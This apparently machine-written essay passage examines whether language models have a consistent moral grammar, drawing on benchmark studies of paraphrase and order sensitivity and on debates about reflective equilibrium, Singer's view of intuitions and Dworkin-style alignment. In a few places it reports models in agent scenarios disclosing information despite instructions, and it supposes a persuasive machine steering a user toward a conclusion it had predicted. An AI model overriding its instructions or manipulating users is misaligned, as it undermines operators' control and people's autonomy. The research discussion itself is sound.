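|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Both GPT models did about as well as they would have by ignoring the changes, and the other two did a little better. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but that training gave it no advantage here.

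The near-perfect match on the original scenarios shows only that the models could tell good from bad in obvious cases. People rated every scenario clearly good or clearly bad, so a program that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would have reached a correlation of 0.99.

Some of the new scenarios, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, are so strange that a model might treat them as typing errors, despite instructions not to. The responses to the prisoner example are harder to explain this way. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar wording rather than similar meaning. This conclusion fits GPT-4o mini better than Llama, which adjusted many of its ratings. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, or build on one that is, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would do.

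An earlier experiment tested a distinction that matters more to moral grammar, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues generated dilemmas of both kinds in 2024, and people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all rated harm as a means less permissible. The models therefore responded to a difference that most of Cushman's participants couldn't state. But their training data could have included discussions of double effect, so even this result doesn't rule out a facsimile.

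### Paraphrases that should change nothing

A competent judge should also give the same verdict when only the wording changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model played an AI agent in three scenarios. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, it can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a customer asks about a financial company's data policies, and the company's agent is supposed to send a link instead of answering.

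The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of stakes, and ran each combination 100 times. The largest difference that paraphrasing alone made at any one level was 46 percentage points for Mistral Large, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 runs each, chance alone would typically produce a difference of no more than about 12 points between the highest and lowest of five paraphrases.

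These are worst cases, because each is the largest of 15 differences. The models did respond to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the verdicts either moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

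A model can respond sensibly to stakes and still have an enormous worst case. Suppose that the chance of recommending the upgrade is

P(recommend) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10v)),

where v falls from 3 at the lowest price to −3 at the highest, and the wording can raise or lower v by 0.5. Price then affects v six times as much as wording does. At the lowest and highest prices, the wording makes practically no difference. But at a middle price, where v would otherwise be 0, it can move the chance from 0.7% to 99.3%. A difference of 99 points therefore doesn't show that wording usually matters more than content. It does mean that a developer who tests one wording of a close case may learn almost nothing about how the model will handle another.

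Libert's group also settled the dilemma by adding that everyone involved wanted the same action and that the agent had permission to take it. In the scenario about data policies, GPT-5.4 always chose that action, although its answers were erratic without the added information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only about 72% of the time. Its tendency to disclose was so strong that it sometimes gave details even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

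Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability. A model may have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. Researchers who retest people have the same trouble telling slips from the lack of a settled view. Libert and colleagues conclude that such models are not currently the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion, especially since training might reduce the instability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models than the ones in this study.

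### A fair comparison with people

Nobody gave Libert's scenarios to people, but people's judgments also shift with wording. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, mentioning deaths instead of lives saved shifted the philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points, about the same as Mistral's worst case. However, they used a contrast psychologists already knew was powerful, while Libert's paraphrases were meant to be neutral.

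Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder made a more direct comparison in 2025 by giving the same dilemmas to people and to models from 2024. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked about not doing something instead of doing it. On this evidence, the judgments of models from that generation were less stable than people's, which are not very stable either.

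Translating a dilemma is another change that often should not affect the judgment. In 2024 Zhijing Jin and colleagues put dilemmas based on the Moral Machine to 19 models in more than 100 languages, and found that how well a model's choices matched human ones varied considerably by language. Some variation in a model's choices could be appropriate, because speakers of different languages disagree about matters such as sparing the young. People's verdicts can also depend on the language used. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

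A model also learns from the writing of people who disagree with one another, so it isn't obvious whose moral grammar it should have. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models' judgments matched people's when people agreed, but when people were divided, the models didn't reflect the range of opinion and relied on fewer values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. A linguist would describe each dialect separately, but a model that gives everybody the majority's verdict doesn't help a researcher describe different groups' moral grammars.

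### Whether models rank wrongs consistently

Someone who weighs how wrong things are, and judges A worse than B and B worse than C, should also judge A worse than C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for this consistency. It used six sets of seven short scenarios, ranging from severe wrongs to mild ones. Within a set, each scenario violated a different value: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The models had to choose the worse scenario in each of a set's 21 pairs, with every pair presented in both orders. That made 12 tests for each model and 60 in all.

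The researchers didn't have to ask repeatedly, because they could read off the probability that a model assigned to each answer.

| What the 21 probabilities had to fit | Passed, all models (of 60) | Passed, GPT-5.2 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time for every pair | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 | 6 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 | 5 |

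Passing 36 of 60 tests is far better than chance. There are 2^21 = 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 questions with two options each, and only 7! = 5,040 of them fit a ranking of seven items, so a model that favoured one answer at random in each pair would pass about once in 416 tests. The test is also easy to fail, because a model that follows a perfect ranking except for one reversed pair fails unless the two items are adjacent in the ranking, which is true of only 6 of the 21 pairs.

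The effect of order is more worrying. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which scenario came first changed the resulting ranking or the pattern of violations. A single reversed pair counts as a change, so many of the changes may be small, but some were large. In one set, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 tests, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study put the same two values first and last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. Averaging over different scenarios can create a ranking that the model never used, much as the percentages for Ned and Oscar can suggest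 a principle that few individuals follow. Averaging over the two orders of the options is still a sensible way to cancel out a preference for whichever comes first.

The five models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems do first. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide the probabilities they needed. Reasoning before answering might make the rankings more consistent, or it might only produce better explanations for inconsistent choices.

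### Listing what matters in a case

A model could also be inconsistent in its verdicts and still recognise what is morally important. Kilov and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on this. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers to published scenarios without being told who or what had written them. Four models did significantly better than ordinary people at identifying the important features, and none did worse. The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three models did significantly worse than people on these, and none did significantly better.

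The differences are small, though the researchers call this a striking reversal. Their figures imply that assessors preferred GPT-4o's list of features to the human one about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each scenario with the first answer from each model. The second set of scenarios was both new and full of irrelevant detail, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the weaker result.

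Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on that study, has since become more optimistic. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), he and Menghang Zhu re-examine MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form answers usually covered 60 to 75% of these points. But a writer can know a point and still leave it out of an essay, so Zhu and Lazar also asked the models to write rubrics. For 100 cases, they had another language model check how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

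| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its rubric | Covered by its free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also listed many points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' rubrics seemed to have the most unique points, 11 larger models still listed 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's standard. When language models rewrote these criteria, the average score for free answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

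This is good evidence that models know which considerations people raise, and that the original benchmark underestimated them. It is weaker evidence of competence, because the small models did almost as well as the large ones. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or a long list of general points will match most rubrics. Using a language model as the judge is a further risk. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem, because the judge needs the same ability that is being tested. It proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features after irrelevant changes to the case, which requires no list of correct answers.

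Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric is different from weighing considerations and reaching a sound recommendation. The difference matters for moral grammar because a list of considerations, like a weighted sum, leaves out how the parts of an act relate to each other. The list for Frank's case would therefore be much the same as the list for Denise's.

In a separate essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar argues that today's best models probably reason about morality better than the median person. He thinks they pick up some of this ability just from predicting text, although later training includes a lot of explicit moral instruction. He also distinguishes recognising reasons from acting on them, and says his own research has mostly been about the former. His optimism is therefore compatible with Libert's results, which concern what agents do.

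### Looking inside the models

Two models, or a model and a person, can agree on a verdict and still represent the case differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and 867 people in two groups about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked these versions by the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In Mikhail's terms, they reached similar verdicts from different structural descriptions, at least of the doctor's motives. The models' verdicts might therefore differ from people's in cases where the verdict depends on motive.

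Researchers can look for such descriptions directly in a model whose internal workings are open to inspection, whereas with people they have to infer them from answers to questions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five types of moral concern in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models are medium-sized open models, mostly from 2024, not the strongest systems of 2026.

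As a model reads a text, its internal state at each stage is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Yu's group averaged the states for scenarios about one concern, such as care, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

v = average(care) − average(contrast).

The result is a direction in that space. If it represents care, posts that people have labelled as being about care should lie further along it than other posts. The researchers tested this on Reddit posts and found that the models separated the five concerns in much the way people do. The pattern was already present in models trained only to predict text, and later training changed parts of it.

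A direction might reflect a model's state without affecting what it does. To check this, the researchers added a multiple of v to the state h while the model was working,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. This shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways, so the directions do influence their behaviour. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models aren't just imitating moral language.

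That seems right about categories, but categories aren't rules. A model could distinguish texts about loyalty from texts about sanctity by subject matter alone. Similarly, a linguist who found that a model represents nouns and verbs would still have to find out whether it represents the difference between a complement and an adjunct, and whether that difference controls where it allows the short form of "is". The moral equivalent would be a direction that separates harm as a means from harm as a side effect in stories that otherwise use the same words, like well-matched versions of Ned's and Oscar's. If pushing a model along that direction changed its verdict on Ned, and the same direction worked in cases about teacups and speedboats, that would be much better evidence of a rule than any number of matching verdicts.

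## Whether a recovered moral grammar would have any authority

Suppose researchers found such rules in people as well as in language models, and eventually wrote down a complete moral grammar. They could then predict which acts people will judge permissible, but they still wouldn't know which acts are permissible. Prevett's *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics* (1990) states the distinction between "is" and "ought" as the claim that no consistent set of non-moral statements entails a moral one. "Nearly everyone's judgments follow this rule" is a non-moral statement, so it can't show by itself that anyone ought to follow the rule.

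### Whole communities in error

Linguists rarely have to ask whether a recovered grammar has authority, because a rule of English is correct if it matches what English speakers accept, apart from slips. In the eighteenth century, people said "the house is building". When some began to say "the house is being built", critics called it bad English. Today it is the normal form, and it would make no sense to suggest that all English speakers are getting it wrong.

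Many societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, and a moral grammar that matched their judgments would have permitted it. If widespread acceptance determined what is right, as it determines what is grammatical, the first people to condemn slavery would have been mistaken until enough others agreed with them. Most people find this impossible to believe, though some relativists may accept it.

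It is less clear that the moral grammar itself was at fault. Slave owners stood to gain from their verdicts, so a filter for considered judgments would exclude those verdicts. The enslaved also belonged to the community, and a researcher who asked only free people would have missed many objections to slavery. Some people had false beliefs about those they enslaved, so they may have applied a sound rule to a faulty description of the case. But false beliefs don't explain every case, since Roman jurists wrote that slavery was contrary to nature and still treated it as lawful. Perhaps self-interest explains this too, but it is possible that some people's principles permitted slavery.

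Large numbers of speakers can also misjudge a sentence. Prevett's example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which most people reject until someone points out that it means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". But their first judgment is wrong by the standard of their own grammar, and linguists have no higher standard to apply. In morality, people can ask whether the rules themselves are wrong.

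### Whether arguments can change a verdict

In 2007 the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob criticised the comparison with grammar in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal*. According to Dupoux's summary in a seminar report, *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), they accept that moral intuitions are partly automatic, unconscious and biologically determined. But they think these intuitions also interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on social background. For example, someone who learns that fish feel pain may decide that angling is wrong, but no discovery about Joe would make the phrase "more foolish than Joe's" sound right.

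Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser replied in 2008 that the critics were rejecting too much. In 2010 they and Bryce Huebner defended the comparison in *The Linguistic Analogy*, which describes ordinary moral judgments as the output of a dedicated faculty and "largely immune to the effects of context". A defender of this view can explain the angler's case by saying that the new belief changed the description of the act but not the moral rules. The defender can also say that a person may later reason about the faculty's judgment and reject it.

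Both answers are possible, but they could make the claim of immunity untestable if every verdict that an argument changes counts as coming from outside the faculty. The claim also fits poorly with the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found.

Argument can sometimes change judgments about grammar too. Most people reject "Buffalo buffalo buffalo" until they learn that it has the same structure as "Men admire women". This argument shows speakers a structure that their grammar already allows. A moral argument can do the same by pointing out a feature of the case that someone overlooked, but it can also persuade them to give up a rule they hold.

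Hauser and his co-authors concede much of this when they say that people may consciously use a moral principle once researchers uncover it, whereas knowing the principles of syntax doesn't change how even distinguished linguists talk. Rawls thought the contrast was less sharp, and that a theory of grammar might slightly change a person's sense of what is grammatical. But he called moral philosophy "Socratic" because people who see the principles behind their judgments may want to change those judgments, even if the principles fit them perfectly.

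In linguistics, a grammar that perfectly fit speakers' judgments would normally need no further justification. But in Cushman's experiments, some people recognised that they had judged harm through physical contact more severely and didn't want to defend the distinction. A moral grammar that included the contact principle would correctly describe these people's judgments, even though they would reject the principle.

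### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

Rawls's method for revising judgments and principles together is called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Two cases that Hauser's group used can illustrate the method. In one, John can save a stranger's leg by driving him to hospital, but he would have to spend $200 on new car seats. In the other, someone receives a letter from UNICEF asking for $50 to save 25 children. Suppose Anna thinks that John must help, but that the person who gets the letter may throw it away.

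Anna first checks whether these are considered judgments. She is calm and understands both cases, but she often throws such letters away herself, so she has some stake in the second verdict.

Next she looks for a principle that would explain her judgments and extend to new cases. She tries "If you can prevent serious harm at a small cost to yourself, you must." This fits her verdict on John but conflicts with her verdict on the letter, so she has to revise something.

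She could limit the principle to people nearby. To test this, she imagines John is a hundred miles away, sees the injured man on a security camera, and can send an ambulance for $200. She thinks he must still help, so distance doesn't seem to be what matters. She could also say that plenty of other people can answer UNICEF's letter. But if ten other drivers had passed the injured man without stopping, she would still think John had to stop.

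So far, Anna has considered only her own judgments and a few principles. Philosophers call the result narrow reflective equilibrium. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. She learns from psychologists that people give more readily to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones. This could explain why the letter doesn't move her, and she doesn't believe that children matter less when she doesn't know their names. So she gives up her judgment about the letter and keeps the principle.

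Anna's use of psychology also meets the philosopher Norman Daniels's condition that a background theory should have support of its own. A theory that rested on the same judgments as the principle would give the principle no extra support. The research on giving is based on how much people donate, not on anyone's opinion about John.

Anna may still need to limit how much the principle can require in total. After she sends $50, it seems to require another $50, and then another, until the cost is no longer small. The philosopher Peter Unger, who wrote the original versions of these two cases, argued in 1996 that morality does require a great deal.

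People often revise or reject the principle instead. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who considers the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a particular lie would not be wrong.

### Why Daniels rejected the comparison with linguistics

The philosopher R. M. Hare objected to Rawls's comparison soon after *A Theory of Justice* appeared. He accepted that linguists can test a grammar against what speakers say. But he thought the only "moral" theories that people's judgments can test are anthropological ones, about what people think they ought to do.

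In *On Some Methods of Ethics and Linguistics*, Daniels (1980) defended reflective equilibrium from this objection by giving up the comparison. He accepted that narrow equilibrium closely resembles the study of syntax. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* likewise says that narrow equilibrium may describe a person's moral competence as a grammar describes their syntactic competence. But Daniels argued that moral philosophers have the further task of choosing between competing moral conceptions.

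As Prevett explains Daniels's argument, a linguist may overrule a speaker's judgment only by treating it as a performance error. In wide equilibrium, people can also overrule judgments that accurately express their competence. Anna's verdict on the letter, for example, may have followed from a principle she really used, that identified victims count for more, but she was still free to reject that principle. Daniels therefore says that if the aim is to describe a competence at all, it is a hypothetical one, which the person would have after hearing certain arguments and revising their beliefs.

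He thinks choosing between systems of logic is a closer comparison. Classical logic lets us infer a statement from the denial of its denial, but intuitionistic logic doesn't always allow this. A survey of how people reason wouldn't settle which logic to use, because people commit fallacies and the choice also depends on views about proof and truth.

Prevett thinks Daniels gave up the comparison too easily. Her main reply is that a theory can use people's judgments as evidence without being about those judgments. Astronomers rely on observations, which are mental events, but their theories are about stars. Moral judgments could likewise be evidence about right and wrong. The philosopher W. D. Ross believed this, and called the convictions of thoughtful people "the data of ethics". As Schwind explains, Ross's followers treat mature, careful people as well placed to recognise moral principles,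 rather than trying to derive an "ought" from the fact that people hold these convictions. The claim that such people are well placed needs its own defence.

This answers Hare only if moral judgments are reliable enough to be evidence. Speakers' judgments about their own language are reliable, because people who were badly mistaken about it could hardly speak it. Prevett suggests a partial equivalent for morality. Serious inequality tends to make societies unstable, so over time people may learn to recognise norms that give everyone's interests equal weight. But she adds that this applies only when those who suffer from the inequality can act on their own behalf. Slavery takes away much of that ability, so her argument gives the least support to moral judgments in slave societies, where they most needed correcting.

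She also argues that the idea of a performance error could justify more revision than Daniels allows. In one of her examples, a person believes in social equality but ignores women's interests because of an unconscious association between women and caring for others. If the association is a distortion, correcting it reveals the person's competence rather than replacing it. This is plausible here, partly because the person already accepts equality. Prevett acknowledges, however, that identifying such distortions requires some moral assumptions. A person who had never accepted equality would have to change principles, which fits Daniels's description better.

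Carchidi (2019), in *The Nature of Morals*, tries to explain moral progress without giving up the idea of a universal moral grammar. He thinks people from different moral traditions can reason their way towards the innate core they share, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was a major step in this process. The commission that drafted it had 18 members, from countries including China, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union, and United Nations staff prepared more than 400 pages of commentary on the world's ideas about rights.

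The drafters' impressive agreement is weak evidence of an innate core, because they had just lived through the same war, were negotiating, and left aside the question of what human rights are based on. Even a shared core might not favour human rights. If it includes the common partiality towards one's own group, moral progress may sometimes require people to move away from it.

### Whether intuitions are relics

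The philosopher Peter Singer doubts that moral intuitions deserve even the provisional trust that reflective equilibrium gives them. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he offers an evolutionary explanation of why people condemn Frank's push but allow Denise's switch. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could harm each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. They evolved a strong emotional reaction to such violence. Switches that divert trains are too recent for people to have evolved a reaction to them.

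Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies the different verdicts, and that Frank should push the man. He thinks culture can also mislead people. Someone who has given up Christianity may still have intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia that come from nearly two thousand years of Christian influence.

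If Singer is right, even a moral grammar that everyone shared would have no special authority. A common evolutionary history would explain the ranking of trolley cases that Awad and colleagues found in all 42 countries, whether or not the ranking was justified. Singer also rejects the idea that a moral theory has to fit people's intuitions as a scientific theory has to fit observations. A moral theory is supposed to answer the question of what people ought to do, and he thinks the best one might contradict every common intuition.

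The argument's strength depends on which principle people use. If they object only to muscular force, it is hard to see why that should matter so much. But the evidence suggests that they also object to harm as a means, and that they make a similar distinction about breaking teacups. Many philosophers think that using a person as a means matters in itself, and an evolutionary explanation of the reaction to violence doesn't show that they are wrong. An accurate description of people's principles is therefore useful even to someone who plans to criticise them.

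Defenders of intuitions usually argue that every moral theory has to start from some judgments, including Singer's, which needs the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Singer replies that this is a rational intuition and not an evolved reaction, since evolution would not have favoured equal concern for all strangers. He also cites Greene's early finding that people who approved of the push took longer to answer, as though they had used reasoning to overcome an emotion. The later reanalysis of Greene's data weakens that evidence.

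Singer's point about concern for strangers is better, but evolution could easily have given people a preference for saving more members of their own group, which reasoning then extended to everyone. In that case, the judgment that five deaths are worse than one would also have a partly evolved origin. Singer admits that it is hard even to say what it means for a moral judgment to have a rational basis. His view that the method of killing doesn't matter is also a moral judgment, though a plausible one.

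Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can include Singer's argument among the background theories that people should consider. Singer doesn't object, but says that a method that can absorb any criticism is "close to vacuous". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method still doesn't let anyone declare in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another should be ignored. Singer may still persuade people to distrust their reaction to pushing, but he has to do it by argument, and his own judgment about the numbers is also open to challenge.

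### What a machine should copy

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares an AI model with a judge. A judge looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to a new case, much as a model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new request. When several rules fit the earlier decisions equally well, the judge has to choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo's account draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should find an interpretation that fits past decisions and puts them in their best light.

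One of Dworkin's examples is an English case about a woman whose family had been in a car accident. She wasn't there, but about two hours later she went to the hospital, learned that one of her children had died, and saw how badly her husband and other children were hurt. Courts had already compensated people for the shock of witnessing an accident. Those decisions fitted both a rule covering only shock suffered at or near the scene and a rule covering any shock the careless driver could have foreseen. Dworkin thought the first rule drew an arbitrary line. In 1982 the House of Lords decided in the woman's favour.

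When two rules fit the same verdicts, a psychologist tries to find out which one people use, while Dworkin's judge asks which one best justifies the verdicts. A machine that followed Dworkin's approach would therefore need moral standards as well as cases. Caputo pairs this approach with Constitutional AI, which supplies such standards as written principles, and asks whose values those principles should reflect. The cases can't settle that question, because Singer and a defender of double effect would interpret the same trolley verdicts very differently.

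The requirement to fit past decisions also limits how much the machine could correct. Dworkin argued in 1975 that American judges who opposed slavery had misunderstood their own law when they returned people who had escaped, because the law's general principles favoured freedom. This kind of argument works only if the past contains better principles to appeal to.

A machine that learns values could copy people's present judgments, the principles behind those judgments, or the way people revise both. In Anna's case, only the third would lead the machine to conclude that she should send the money:

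| What the machine copies | What it concludes about the letter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her present judgments | She may throw it away | It keeps her mistakes and has little to guide it in new cases |
| The principle behind them, that identified victims count for more | She may throw it away | It extends the principle, for example by saving one named hiker instead of vaccinating a thousand children |
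| The way she revises both | She should send the money | The result depends on which arguments she would hear, and in what order |

The comparison with grammar suggests copying a person's principles rather than her judgments. This handles new cases better, but it also applies her mistakes more widely and more consistently than she would herself.

Copying the way she revises could correct such mistakes. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar goal called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It has the same difficulty as Daniels's hypothetical competence, because someone has to decide which arguments the person would hear. Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria by different routes. Someone who starts out firmly convinced of something terrible may still believe it after revising.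 A persuasive machine could also lead Anna to whatever conclusion it had predicted.

The machine could instead leave the revising to Anna. It would act on her present judgments, show her the principles it had inferred, and change its behaviour when she accepted or rejected them. This relies on a difference from grammar that Hauser pointed out: people can change their moral judgments after learning the principles behind them. It is safer for Anna than having a machine guess what she would conclude, but it is slow, and other people may suffer while she thinks. In a slave society, a machine that took its values from slave owners would have kept enforcing slavery until they changed their minds.
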